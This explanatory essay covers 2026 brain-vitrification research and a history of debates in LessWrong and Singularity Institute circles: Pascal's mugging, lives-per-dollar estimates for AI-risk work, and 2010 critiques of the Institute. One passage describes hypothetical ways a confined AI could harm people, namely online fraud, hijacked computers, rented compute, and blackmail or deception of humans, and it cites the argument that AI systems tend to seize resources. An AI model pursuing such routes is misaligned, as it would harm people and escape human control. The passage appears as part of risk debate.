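The most important result of 2026 was the brief recovery of the adult mouse hippocampus after vitrification, both in slices and inside the whole brain, which German, Akdas and colleagues report in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (2026). Their university, FAU, reports in *Extremely deep-frozen region of brain can process electrical learning stimuli again* (2026) that the team cooled tissue to −130°C, saw no change in its fine structure under the electron microscope, and found that electrical signals restarted by themselves after thawing. If synapses work again after warming, vitrification cannot have destroyed everything that made them work, which counts against the most sweeping reading of kalla724's comment. The experiment did not test whether a mouse would still remember anything.

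Alexander German, the lead author, told BBC Science Focus (*We're closer than ever to bringing back life from cryogenic freezing*) that the study was a proof of principle and did not show that a whole organism could survive. The protective chemicals soak into a slice from every side, but in a whole brain they have to pass from the blood vessels into the tissue, which the blood-brain barrier makes very difficult. A whole brain can also warm unevenly, which can crack the tissue or let ice form.

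Cryonics patients have the further problem that they are already dead when the procedure begins. Al Bayan's *تجربة ناجحة لحفظ الدماغ من التلف بعد الوفاة* (June 2026) reported an American company's announcement that it could preserve the brain's fine structure after death. The difficulty may be starting soon enough. One cryonics activist commenting on Hanson's polls wrote that the aldehyde method has to start within about 20 minutes, which in practice means a planned, medically assisted death. A commenter from Oregon Brain Preservation, which offers the method, disagreed, writing that a brain can also be soaked in the chemicals when it is too late to pump them through its blood vessels.

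## Lives saved per dollar and the problem of tiny probabilities, 2007 to 2013

Someone deciding whether to sign up for cryonics weighs the price against the chance of another life. Supporters of the Singularity Institute did a similar calculation for everyone on Earth and concluded that a dollar spent on AI risk would save several lives. In 2007, before the best-known of these calculations, Yudkowsky described how badly such reasoning can go wrong when the payoff is huge and the probability is tiny.

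### The mugger's arithmetic

In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007), a post on Overcoming Bias, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger.

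Let N be the number of victims, and d the amount by which refusing to pay raises the chance that they die. The expected loss from refusing is d × N. A very sceptical person might put d at 10^-30. If the stranger threatens 10^40 people, the expected loss is

10^-30 × 10^40 = 10^10,

or ten billion lives, which is more than everyone on Earth. If the sceptic lowers d to 10^-60, the stranger can threaten 10^70 people and the answer stays the same.

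Yudkowsky pointed out that the obvious defence, trusting a claim less the larger it is, fails under Solomonoff induction, a standard formal version of Occam's razor. Solomonoff induction halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. A few more arrows take only a few more bits, but they increase the number of victims by far more than they reduce the probability. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, but he worried that an AI that simply followed the formula would have no such instinct. He had no solution and invited philosophers to find one.

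He thought Pascal's original wager was easier to answer, because for every god who rewards belief one can imagine another who punishes it. A commenter tried the same reply on the mugger, arguing that paying was as likely to kill people as to save them. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, so the two possibilities do not quite cancel, and with 3^^^^3 lives at stake even the smallest imbalance is enough to favor paying. A third pointed out that anyone who names a big enough number can control a person who accepts this reasoning.

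In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) retold the story as a dialogue in which the mugger promises a reward instead of making a threat. The mugger assures Pascal that the offer involves only finite values, and Pascal hands over his wallet.

### Salamon's calculation

Anna Salamon, who worked at the Institute, gave the last talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit. She argued that people make better decisions if they write down rough estimates, using AI risk as her example. A LessWrong post, *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, lists her inputs. The last column gives the running product.

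| Salamon's step | Chance | Chance so far |
|---|---|---|
| People build advanced AI before something else kills them | 80% | 80% |
| AI without safeguards would kill everyone | 80% | 64% |
| People manage to create safeguards | 40% | 26% |
| Current work is what saves them | 30% | 8% |

The exact product is 7.7 per cent, which accounts of the talk give as 7. This is the chance that present work prevents AI from killing everyone. On her figures, the chance that AI kills everyone is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 38 per cent. A blogger for The New Atlantis, an American magazine, attended the Summit and in 2009 mistakenly reported the 7 per cent as the risk from AI, guessing that it meant a 7 per cent chance of the world ending.

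Seven per cent of 7 billion people is 490 million expected lives. From this, Salamon estimated that each $100 of funding, or each half-day of work, would save about 800 lives. Eight lives per dollar implies a total cost of roughly $61 million, and the estimate depends on that cost as much as on any of the four percentages. The estimate is also an average over the whole programme, so a donor cannot tell from it what the next $100 would achieve.

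Salamon told the audience not to trust the calculation too much. But she said she had discussed it with many people and that "the bargain seems robust". If AI improved gradually instead of suddenly, she thought the result might be a tenth as large, which would still be 80 lives per $100.

The inputs are multiplied together, so moderate changes compound quickly. Halving each of the four percentages divides the answer by 16 and leaves 50 lives per $100. If the work also costs ten times as much, the answer falls to 5 lives per $100, or $20 a life, still far below the $1,000 or so that GiveWell estimated for the best health charities. Salamon's figure would have to be about 8,000 times too high before those charities saved more lives per dollar, which is presumably why the bargain looked robust. But that margin doesn't help if an input is really zero or if a donation does harm.

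The LessWrong post raised that second possibility. It gave a 20 per cent chance that intelligence is conceptually clean, in which case Salamon's numbers apply and the result is 0.2 × 7 per cent, or 1.4 per cent. It gave a 60 per cent chance that intelligence is messy and depends on its surroundings, and used lower figures for that case, which added another 1.8 per cent. The two cases call for different research, and if AI turns out to be messy, spending money on proving things about clean designs and discouraging work on messy ones could make matters worse. One reader told the post's author that a statement like "Probability that AI will kill us = 80%" was "entirely devoid of content". Another preferred even a superficial comparison with past cases to a number someone had made up in the shower.

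Participants discussing another charity, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, considered the possibility of harm in more detail. If a programme has a 0.2 per cent chance of preventing human extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of causing it, the risk of harm cancels half of its apparent value. One participant thought that nobody could tell which chance was larger for nuclear policy, and so valued a donation at nothing. Someone replied that the two chances were unlikely to be exactly equal, and that with so much at stake it would be worth paying to find out which was larger. The same participant judged the Institute less harshly, reasoning that someone would build AI anyway and that others would take less care.

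### Other people's versions

In 2010 a LessWrong commenter offered a more cautious estimate to someone who had asked to see a calculation. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that unfriendly AI causes extinction within a century, and that spending $10 million a year, or $1 billion in all, cuts this chance by a tenth, simply by making researchers more careful. The commenter concluded that the $1 billion would save about 1 million expected lives at $1,000 each, roughly what the best conventional charities could do. But the inputs give

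0.01 × 0.1 × 7,000,000,000 = 7,000,000,

which is 7 million lives at about $143 each. The person who had asked was not persuaded, because nothing supported the 1 per cent.

Two participants in a 2011 training camp on rationality produced a third estimate, which appeared on LessWrong as *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*. In their model, one researcher chosen at random makes the breakthrough that leads to AI, and humanity survives if that researcher takes safety seriously. They put the risk from AI at 10 per cent. They also assumed that 100 good papers, at $100,000 each, would win over the 30 per cent of researchers who were open to persuasion. The reduction in risk for each dollar is then

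(0.1 × 0.3) / (100 × 100,000) = 3 × 10^-9.

The post multiplied this by 7 billion people and reported a little over two lives per dollar, but the correct product is 21 lives per dollar. This mistake and the 2010 commenter's both made the cause look less attractive than the writers' own assumptions implied, so wishful thinking does not explain them, but they suggest that few readers were checking the sums.

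| Estimate | Cut in the chance of extinction | Cost | Lives per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salamon, 2009 | 7 points | about $61 million (implied) | 800 |
| Commenter, 2010 (corrected) | 0.1 points | $1 billion | 0.7 |
| Training camp, 2011 (corrected) | 3 points | $10 million | 2,100 |

The highest estimate is 3,000 times the lowest. Salamon's is more than a thousand times the commenter's, because their figures for the cut in risk differ by a factor of about 70 and their figures for the cost by a factor of about 16. None of the three writers had data on how much research or persuasion reduces the danger.

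The training-camp post's author was suspicious of such a huge result and asked where a further penalty of a thousand might come from. Yudkowsky suggested that it might come from the fact that worrying about safety does not enable a researcher to build a safe AI, which might need completely different methods. At best, he argued, the researcher would give up, and then somebody else would destroy the world a little later. If persuasion were enough, he wrote, he would be spending practically all his effort on it. Another commenter's discounts came to about a factor of a hundred, which would reduce 21 lives per dollar to 0.2. Someone else stressed that the model belonged to its two authors and that the Institute did not endorse it.

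### The quarrel over "8 lives per dollar"

In September 2013 Alexander Kruel, a persistent critic who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, published a page of figures about the Institute, by then renamed MIRI. One entry, attributed to Salamon, was "8 lives saved per dollar donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute". LessWrong members accused him of misquoting her. They said she had been talking about work on AI risk in general, had warned the audience about the estimate, and no longer stood by it.

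Two years earlier, a commenter on a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011) had checked the transcript and given Salamon's exact words: "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives." The same point was on the slide behind her, so it was not a passing remark. Kruel's arithmetic was right, but the sentence he attributed to her was not hers, and he had added "donated to" the Institute. By April 2013, a reply to Karnofsky that the Institute had paid for cited the same talk and described the figure more accurately as eight lives per dollar of research on AI risk.

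Kruel's reading was still easy to reach. The New Atlantis blogger heard Salamon conclude that people should fund AI research and the Institute. Commenting on the 2011 appeal, Peter Wildeford wrote that eight lives per dollar was "an awful, awful lot" and that he would give his money to the Institute if it was true. Another reader replied that a rough calculation that gave such a result was probably wrong.

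The warning to the audience is a weaker defence of Salamon than Kruel's critics supposed, because she then called the bargain robust. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Institute, thought Kruel had left out important context but disagreed with her that the bargain was robust. Salamon agreed with Muehlhauser. She wrote that the issue now seemed more complicated to her than in 2009, that her estimate of what a donation achieves was lower "(though still high)", and that she would not call any particular calculation robust. She did not give a new figure.

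### Karnofsky's adjustment

By then Holden Karnofsky, a founder of GiveWell who would review the Institute at length in 2012, had published a general objection to such estimates in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). Some people multiply several guesses together and give to whichever charity gets the highest number. Karnofsky complained that this method includes no penalty for ignorance. By this method, someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit should let the child drown if they guess wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two people.

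He used a beer-rating site to show what was missing. The site in effect adds ten average reviews, at 3.66 stars each, to every beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores

(3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13 ≈ 3.97,

while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores about 4.70 and ranks higher, as it should. The added reviews play the part of a prior, meaning what one believes before looking at the particular case.

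A charity has no reviews to count, so Karnofsky used a formula that Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had worked out for GiveWell. It assumes that the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let the prior have mean m and spread (standard deviation) s, and let the estimate be e with an error of spread t. The adjusted value is an average of m and e in which each counts in proportion to one over its spread squared:

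(m/s² + e/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²).

Suppose a typical donation does 1 unit of good, with a spread of 1, and someone estimates that a certain donation does 1,000. If the error in the estimate also has a spread of 1,000, the result is

(1/1 + 1,000/1,000,000) / (1/1 + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 1.001.

The estimate has almost no effect. A more precise estimate of the same size would have a good deal more:

| Spread of the error | Adjusted value |
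|---|---|
| 1 | 500.5 |
| 10 | about 10.9 |
| 100 | about 1.1 |
| 1,000 | about 1.001 |

For Pascal's mugging, Karnofsky set the prior's mean at 0 and its spread at 1, and supposed that a claim of size X also has an error of size X. The formula then gives an expected value of X/(X² + 1), which is slightly less than 1/X. This value falls as the threat grows, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. People who defend a huge estimate often say that it would be good enough even if it were 99.99 per cent likely to be wrong. For a claim of a million units, that reasoning gives a value of 100, while Karnofsky's formula gives about a millionth. He found the same fault in the way Ord and colleagues had allowed for the chance that their own method was mistaken.

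Toby Ord agreed in the comments that estimates need adjusting, and said the charity he had founded already did so informally. But he thought a bell curve was the wrong prior for Pascal's mugging and for the collider. Under a bell curve, a value ten spreads above the average is only about 10^-22 times as likely as the average, and 1,000 units in the example above is 999 spreads away. The formula gives the claim almost no weight largely because the prior already treats such a value as virtually impossible.

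A prior with heavier tails, which gives extreme values more probability, can lead to a very different answer. Suppose that 99 per cent of donations do 1 unit of good and 1 per cent do 1,000. The average is about 11 before anyone makes an estimate, and the same noisy estimate of 1,000 raises it to about 17, compared with 1.001 under the normal prior. But if only one donation in a million does 1,000 units, the average after the estimate is about 1.002. Karnofsky later wrote that the crucial question is whether the chance of having an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises.

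Carl Shulman, who did research for the Institute, argued that history counts against thin tails. Vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical efforts in rich ones, yet under a normal prior such a difference would have been almost impossible. He also argued that if humanity has a reasonable chance of a long future, then some efforts to protect it, such as tracking asteroids, must be immensely valuable. Anyone certain that no charity can be that valuable would have to conclude, absurdly, that humanity has no such future. Karnofsky accepted that his model was a simplification, but replied that many actions have looked enormously valuable in rough calculations and few have turned out that way.

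The reply that the Institute paid for used a prior between the two extremes. In its example, one charity in 1,000 can save at least 1,000 lives for $1 million, and one in a million can save at least 100,000. The second claim is a hundred times larger and a thousand times less likely, so Karnofsky's condition holds. But ordinary evidence can overcome odds of a million to one. A traveller who meets an acquaintance in a foreign city soon becomes sure who it is, though the odds against that particular meeting were enormous. The comparison is weaker for AI risk, because people have correctly recognised faces thousands of times, whereas nobody has a record of picking out the charity that prevented an extinction.

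Karnofsky trusted his intuitions more than his formula, and preferred conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of evidence. Amodei went further in the comments, doubting that anyone could make the adjustment precisely enough for it to be useful, except to show that the raw estimate misleads. Another commenter objected that causes may differ in value by many orders of magnitude, which intuition tends to miss. Alexander later defended made-up statistics for the same reason. The formula shows why a rough estimate should be discounted, but how much depends on a prior that neither side could measure.

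### Whether the case for the Institute needed tiny probabilities

Yudkowsky thought most of this did not apply to the Institute. He had argued in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (18 March 2009) that people wrongly compare any argument with a large payoff to Pascal's wager, because the wager's flaw is its low probability, not its large payoff. When readers kept making the comparison, he repeated the point three times in capital letters. He also wrote that he had invented the term "Pascal's mugging" to name a fallacy, and that people working on extinction risks should not argue from low probabilities of large effects.

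He gave two reasons. First, if some ways of reducing the risk have a medium chance of working, money that could go to them should never go to long shots. Second, a person who says that the probability can be as small as you like has stopped caring what the world is like, which he called "logically rude".

Yudkowsky did not think the answer to the mugger was to shrink the prior probability in proportion to the size of the claim. *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky 2013) describes someone who does this when a shabby stranger offers to save 10^(10^100) lives for five dollars. The stranger snaps their fingers and a giant silhouette appears. Someone whose prior was below one in 10^(10^100) must still believe that the offer is bogus, because no evidence a human could take in would raise the probability enough. The same objection applies, on a smaller scale, to Karnofsky's bell curve.

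Hanson had suggested a milder penalty. Very few people can ever decide the fate of N others, so the prior chance of being one of them should fall in proportion to 1/N. The N in the expected value then cancels, leaving only the strength of the evidence. A mugger with million-to-one evidence would count as if a million lives were at stake, however many lives he claimed were at stake. If the future could hold 10^50 people, someone who claims to affect all of them would need 166 bits of evidence, as strong as 166 coin tosses in a row all landing the way a theory predicted. One commenter described this as "just" 166 bits. Another was astonished by the word "just", since 166 bits is a great deal of independent evidence for a new argument.

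The published calculations mostly support Yudkowsky. Salamon claimed a 7 per cent chance of success. In the training-camp model, risk fell by 3 percentage points, and even the cautious commenter of 2010 estimated a cut of 0.1 percentage points. Any single dollar has only a few chances in a billion of making the difference, but so does a single vote or a small gift to medical research. These small chances add up to a substantial chance when enough people contribute, whereas paying a thousand muggers would still almost certainly achieve nothing.

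His account fits less well with what some supporters said. Karnofsky reported meeting many people who thought charities working to prevent extinction must be the best, because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. One LessWrong commenter claimed that giving $1 a year would save an expected 10^18 lives, more than a hundred million times the number of people then living. A critic objected that this counted people centuries from now as fully as those alive today, though a discount of 5 per cent a year for 300 years would divide the figure by only about two million. The reply that the Institute funded also acknowledged that supporters had sometimes argued "if there's even a chance", but denied that the Institute reasoned this way.

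People also disagreed about what counts as a tiny probability. One potential donor thought that even unlimited funding would reduce the total risk by only about 1 per cent, and that even this figure might be far too high because people are so bad at estimating small chances. Someone replied that he could hardly be 97 per cent sure people had so little control over the future. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets the threshold much lower, on the grounds that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks. By that standard, none of the three calculations resembles Pascal's mugging.

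When the journalist Dylan Matthews raised the objection again years later, Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) replied that the AI risk movement neither depended on the argument from tiny probabilities nor used it very often. Without that argument, the case rests on medium-sized probabilities, such as Salamon's 30 per cent chance that current work would be what saved everyone, which was also a guess.

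## The demand for a written argument about AI risk, 2010

Salamon had presented her estimate in a conference talk, and most of the other estimates were in blog posts and comments. Anyone who wanted to check the reasoning had to piece it together from hundreds of pages. In the second half of 2010, three people who knew the Institute complained about this in public. Alexander Kruel, who later opposed the Institute in the quarrel over "8 lives per dollar", was then one of its donors. Jonah Sinick, who criticized cryonics as a charity, was a graduate student in pure mathematics. Ben Goertzel built AI systems and had been the Institute's Director of Research.

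### "A castle in the air"

Kruel's post, "Should I believe what the SIAI claims?", appeared on LessWrong in August under his username, XiXiDu. He wrote that he could follow many of the site's arguments but could not tell whether their premises were true. The case for the Institute combined probabilities that depended on other probabilities, and he asked what data supported them. He objected that people were giving considerable sums even though no outsider had examined the reasoning and it had not been peer reviewed. He called the argument "a castle in the air", which could be consistent and still be fiction.

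Kruel had used the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the world, as an example of a speculation that people on LessWrong treated as settled. Yudkowsky had written a long series of posts arguing that the interpretation was obviously true, and he first asked whether Kruel had read them. If Kruel had read them and still could not see that it was obviously true, Yudkowsky replied, his real question was what someone without enough general intelligence to follow the arguments should believe about the Institute. If Kruel had not read them, Yudkowsky said, he should, and he would then stop supposing that his smart friends and favourite science-fiction writers knew something LessWrong did not.

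Even people who agreed with Yudkowsky about the physics disliked this answer. One commenter would not accept an unorthodox view of physics from any non-professional, because Yudkowsky could have argued for it "with completely made-up claims" and a lay reader would never know. Kruel called this probably the best comment so far. More reading could not give him what he wanted, because someone who lacks the background to spot an error in the first ten posts will not spot one in the next hundred, which is why people ask for outside review.

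Yudkowsky had also taken Kruel for someone looking for an excuse not to help. When he learned that Kruel donated to the Institute, he apologised and said donors should mention their donations in such posts because they would get more consideration, though Kruel had already mentioned his. The user HughRistik thought that a charity should justify itself at several levels of detail to the people it asks for money, even if it has to repeat itself. The thread grew to more than 600 comments. Several readers said they had voted for the post although it was badly written, and one suspected that others shared Kruel's doubts but feared ridicule.

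Kruel's second argument was that hardly anyone except Yudkowsky seemed alarmed. He asked why the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, Hanson, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and AI pioneers such as Marvin Minsky were not using all their influence to warn people. This argument was weaker, partly because some of his examples were wrong and partly because experts' silence was hard to interpret, as it was for cryonics. Vinge had written that human extinction was one possible result. Carl Shulman, the researcher who had argued with Karnofsky about priors, reported that Hanson put the chance of a very small group's AI taking over the world at about 1 per cent, and existential risk from AI of all kinds between 1 and 50 per cent. The philosopher David Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100 and took the danger seriously. According to another commenter, Chalmers would probably have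 said nothing in public for some time if the Institute had not invited him to speak, because the subject carried a stigma.

### Antipredictions

A commenter then asked whether the argument was a long chain, with every link so close to certain that the whole chain was too, or a web that could lose a few strands and still hold. Yudkowsky answered that it was neither. He said the positive arguments were short, and the length came from refuting fallacies and objections, which people can produce endlessly. He called many of the key claims antipredictions.

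An antiprediction sounds like a bold forecast but only denies a much more specific one. For example, saying "Ticket 4,817 will not win the lottery" takes no knowledge of the draw, and anyone who thinks that ticket will win needs to explain why. Yudkowsky thought people unconsciously expect an AI to resemble a person, and that the long arguments were meant to dislodge this expectation. His first example about AI was that most possible artificial minds would not run at human speed, and since the slow ones that never speed up will not matter, the fast ones are the worry. His second was that most possible artificial minds are unfriendly, and most of the methods people intuitively think of for building a friendly one will fail.

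To put numbers on the first example, suppose an AI's speed could lie anywhere from a thousandth of human speed to a million times human speed, with every factor of ten equally likely. The chance that it falls within a factor of two of human speed is about 7 per cent. If we drop everything slower than that range, as Yudkowsky does, about 90 per cent of what remains is more than twice as fast as a person. But if the possible speeds run only from a tenth of human speed to ten times human speed, that share falls to 54 per cent. An antiprediction therefore still depends on a judgement about what is possible, which in this example largely determines the result.

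Fast thinking is also not the same as fast results. A user called rwallace objected that the claim ignored the general form of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the other parts allow. Suppose that thinking takes 90 per cent of the time in a research project and waiting for experiments takes the other 10. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster finishes the project

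1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1,000) ≈ 9.9

times sooner. That is a large gain, but a hundred times smaller than the gain in thinking speed. A defender could answer that an AI would need fewer experiments, or could do more of them on a computer, but that needs an argument of its own.

The second example has a more serious problem, because nobody builds an AI by drawing one at random from all possible minds. A LessWrong member called Rain defended Yudkowsky's claim by saying that randomly chosen matter is more likely to form useless clumps than a new laptop. That is true, but laptops are common because engineers set out to make them. The proportion of friendly minds among all possible minds is very weak evidence of the proportion among the minds people would choose to build, test and sell.

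Yudkowsky remarked that most of the ways people think of for building a friendly AI go wrong. If so, trying to build one is not enough. But this is a claim about engineering, and it needs examples, such as Hibbard's plan to train machines on smiling faces. A reader can reasonably ask how many methods anyone has examined. Another commenter argued that, however slowly AI develops, the future will not go well by human standards unless somebody specifically makes it do so. This too assumes that ordinary efforts to make useful products would not make the future go well.

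Kruel, still unsatisfied, asked how multi-step extrapolation differed from writing fiction if it did not start from evidence. Yudkowsky had admitted that such extrapolation was dangerous, but pointed out that nobody could expect experimental confirmation, because that would require an unfriendly AI to have already destroyed the world.

Kruel doubted that intelligence far above the human level was possible at all, and Gwern Branwen asked what he would accept as proof. Branwen offered the chess program Rybka as evidence. Rybka had a rating of 3265, while Garry Kasparov's peaked at 2851 and a new grandmaster has about 2500, so the program was further above Kasparov than Kasparov was above a new grandmaster. Kruel said this came closer to what he wanted than anything else in the thread, but he thought success at chess was too narrow to show that an AI could overpower humanity.

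A commenter called soreff gave evidence for the other side. In some problems, the best result improves very slowly however much effort goes in. If each attempt at a record is an independent random draw, a thousand attempts will set about 7 records and a million only about 14. He also gave a real example of recursive improvement, a compiler (a program that turns source code into machine code) that compiles itself. The new version runs faster, so it has time to search harder for savings on the next pass, but the improvements soon run out. Branwen replied that a compiler is a special case, because the program it produces has to do exactly what the old one did. These facts don't settle how far an AI could improve itself, but a reader could look them up, which Kruel could not do with a claim about most possible minds.

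### Many routes to one outcome

Kruel also doubted that an AI confined to a computer could do much harm without advanced nanotechnology. To show what he found unconvincing, he made up a story, less likely with each step, in which the AI solves the problems of nanotechnology, sends the solutions to a researcher, buys shares in the resulting company and takes control of it through a front man.

Shulman replied that any specific scenario will have too many details, and that people who ask for scenarios will get them. He listed duller methods, pointing out that criminals already swindle people anonymously online and control millions of hijacked computers. He also noted that anyone can rent computing power, and that intelligence agencies regularly use payment, blackmail and deception to get people to do things for them. Later that month another commenter wrote more generally that the Institute's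 main arguments relied more on disjunctions and antipredictions than on conjunctions and predictions. Engineered viruses, molecular machines and attacks on essential computer systems would each be enough to make a much smarter agent a threat if it chose to be one.

This is a good answer to someone who asks how an AI could do harm, but it offers alternatives for only one step of the argument. Each of those methods requires an AI that is far more capable than people and has some reason to act against them, and listing more methods makes neither condition more probable. For the second condition, a participant called timtyler pointed to Steve Omohundro's paper "The Basic AI Drives", which argues that systems with open-ended goals will tend to improve themselves and acquire resources, even when the goals look innocent.

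Shulman agreed with Kruel's main complaint, acknowledging "a lack of concise, exhaustive, accessible treatments". The Institute did have a short introduction to the risk on its website, and one supporter kept linking to it. Another participant thought it was a good summary but had only reached it through a direct link, and asked whether the site linked to it. The link was in a side panel. When Yudkowsky wrote his comment about antipredictions, a reader suggested turning it into an introduction to the Sequences, which by then ran to several hundred posts.

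People could not be sure what the Institute claimed without an agreed statement. Sinick tried to help by restating Kruel's complaint as six questions, beginning with what evidence the Institute had that the Singularity was near. Yudkowsky asked where anyone had said "near". Sinick pointed to a recorded conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which Yudkowsky had expected superintelligence "in one to ten decades and probably on the lower side of that".

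### Sinick on credibility and on other dangers

Sinick wrote four posts in August. The first, *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), argued that the Institute might be increasing the danger it wanted to prevent. Sinick reported that most of his fellow mathematicians who had heard of Yudkowsky did not believe him, and had become less willing to think about human extinction as a result. As an example of what put them off, Sinick quoted Yudkowsky on what would happen if a meteorite killed him. One colleague would take over responsibility for the planet's safety, and another would look out for a new Eliezer Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky knew of nobody else who could take over the project. Sinick wrote that even if this was true, listeners had no way to check it.

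Sinick believed that donating to the Institute did more harm than good. He recommended that donors withhold their money and tell the Institute they would donate once its staff were careful about such statements. Shulman thought the Institute's effect on the cause's reputation was positive overall. Both relied only on impressions. One reader had become interested in AI risk only because Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning had impressed him, the opposite of what happened to Sinick's friends. Others had lost some trust because in July Yudkowsky had deleted a post by a user called Roko.

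Another commenter, SarahC, thought the trouble went beyond public relations. People who study epidemics have to get through peer review and win government grants, so they learn to justify their claims to strangers, which the Institute had never had to do. She also knew of no reliable way to predict when a technology will be invented, and wanted to know what method, if any, the Institute used and whether it had worked before.

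In "Other Existential Risks", on 17 August, Sinick asked for a comparison between AI and other dangers. He understood the Institute to claim that working on AI was the best use of its resources for preventing a global catastrophe, and that giving to it was the cheapest way for donors to reduce the risk of extinction. To support this, it would have to estimate what the same effort would achieve against nuclear war, asteroids and other dangers, and it had not published such an estimate. He also rejected the appeal to LessWrong's superior rationality, citing Alexander Grothendieck, one of the greatest mathematicians of the 20th century, whose ideas about how to save humanity Sinick considered badly misguided. Several people objected that Yudkowsky had claimed to be more rational than others, not more intelligent. That is a fair distinction, but readers have even less evidence for judging someone's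 rationality than for judging their intelligence.

Shulman had already argued in Kruel's thread that other dangers attract money because people fear smaller versions of them. Governments prepare for engineered plagues because they fear ordinary bioterrorism, and they worry about asteroids that could destroy a country. AI had no such smaller version in 2010, so even the easy work on it had not been done.

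Another commenter used a figure from Bostrom, who had calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth as much, to a utilitarian, as avoiding a delay of 10 million years in settling space. Suppose a nuclear war would set civilisation back by 10,000 years. Cutting the chance of that war by ten percentage points saves an expected 1,000 years, which is worth

1,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0001

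of a percentage point of extinction risk. By this reckoning, anything humanity recovers from hardly counts. The weak point is the word "recovers". Someone else noted that people have already used up most of the coal and oil that is easy to reach, so a collapsed civilisation might never industrialise again. In that case the war would belong with the extinctions, as Sinick thought it should.

### One in a billion

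The third post, "The Importance of Self-Doubt", was about Yudkowsky. Sinick wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to consider himself nearly the most important person in history, and that anyone who believed this of themselves without having visibly changed humanity's fate was suffering from "extreme delusions of grandeur". He said he had once had such delusions himself, believing in high school that God had planned for him to save the human race.

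Yudkowsky replied that this seemed to imply that nobody may ever believe they are saving the world. He objected to forbidding a conclusion on psychological grounds and then using that prohibition to decide questions of fact. Logically he was right, because if superintelligent AI is dangerous and few people are working on it, those few matter a great deal, however it sounds when they say so. When someone worried that Yudkowsky's self-deception might put the universe at risk, he saw the humour in fearing that a man with delusions about his own importance might destroy the world.

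Sinick then put the chance that Yudkowsky would play a critical role in his Friendly AI project at less than one in a billion (10^-9). Yudkowsky answered that he wished the rules of argument allowed him to declare that Sinick had blown himself up. He asked what Sinick thought he knew about Friendly AI that Yudkowsky did not.

One commenter, disappointed that Sinick had been so certain right after accusing someone else of overconfidence, made a rough calculation that came to at least 1 in 10,000. Sinick did not have to accept it. He only had to admit a 10 per cent chance that this model, or one like it, was right. Even if the other 90 per cent goes to his own figure, the average is

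0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-4 ≈ 10^-5,

or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times his limit. To stay below one in a billion, he would have to give the commenter's model a weight of less than 1 in 100,000. Ord and colleagues had used the same arithmetic for collider safety.

Another reply addressed the possible defence that the low figure comes from several unlikely events that all have to happen. For that defence to work, those obstacles must be virtually certain, not just plausible, because any model that leaves some of them out will give a far higher figure and dominate the average.

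Other participants tested whether anyone really holds beliefs this strongly. One commenter imagined a machine that prints only ones if Islam is true, and prints ones and zeros at random if it is false. Ten ones in a row would prove little, since that happens by luck once in 1,024 runs. But 30 in a row happen by luck about once in a billion, so someone who initially gave Islam a one-in-a-billion chance of being true should by then put it at roughly even odds. The commenter suggested that most people would waver well before that, which would mean their real starting probability was higher than they thought.

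A reply showed that such low figures can still be correct. Suppose there are a trillion versions of the religion, each differing from the others by one paragraph of its holy book. Someone picks one at random, and the machine prints 30 ones. The pick had a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right, and the evidence favours it by about a billion to one, so it is still about a thousand times more likely that the ones came up by luck than that the pick was right. Yudkowsky's position in 2010 was different because only a handful of people were working on Friendly AI.

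Near the bottom of the thread, a reader wrote that Yudkowsky was saving the world only if W, X, Y and Z were all true. The reader thought it would be more useful to discuss these claims than his character and, like Kruel, wanted someone who understood them to set them out in a series of posts.

### Accountability and second thoughts

Sinick's last post, "Transparency and Accountability", appeared on 21 August and compared the Institute with GiveWell, which published a list of its own mistakes. Scott Alexander replied that hardly any other charity did this. He argued that a charity fighting tuberculosis can count the cases it prevents, but nobody could have measured the Manhattan Project in "cities destroyed per year" while it was under way. He granted that the Institute was a poor charity by the usual outward signs, but additional evidence from the Sequences and from years of dealing with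 the people involved had changed his mind. It was reasonable for him to rely on that evidence, but a newcomer would still have to rely on the several hundred posts that Kruel could not judge. Sinick answered that the Institute still had not shown why work on AI was the most cost-effective choice, though staff had told him that more was on its way.

In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, posted on 1 October, he listed eight mistakes. He had begun posting during the Singularity Summit, when the Institute's staff were too busy to answer. He had let his temper affect the later posts and had made personal criticisms before trying other ways to make his point. He had also recommended two health charities in poor countries to readers who cared mainly about the far future. He thought that supporting GiveWell's choices would encourage better giving in general and so reduce extinction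 risk in the long run, but he had not explained this. Worst of all, he had not shown the posts to anyone at the Institute first. In long conversations with Shulman afterwards, he learned that he had misunderstood some of its policies and had not known about work that he considered valuable.

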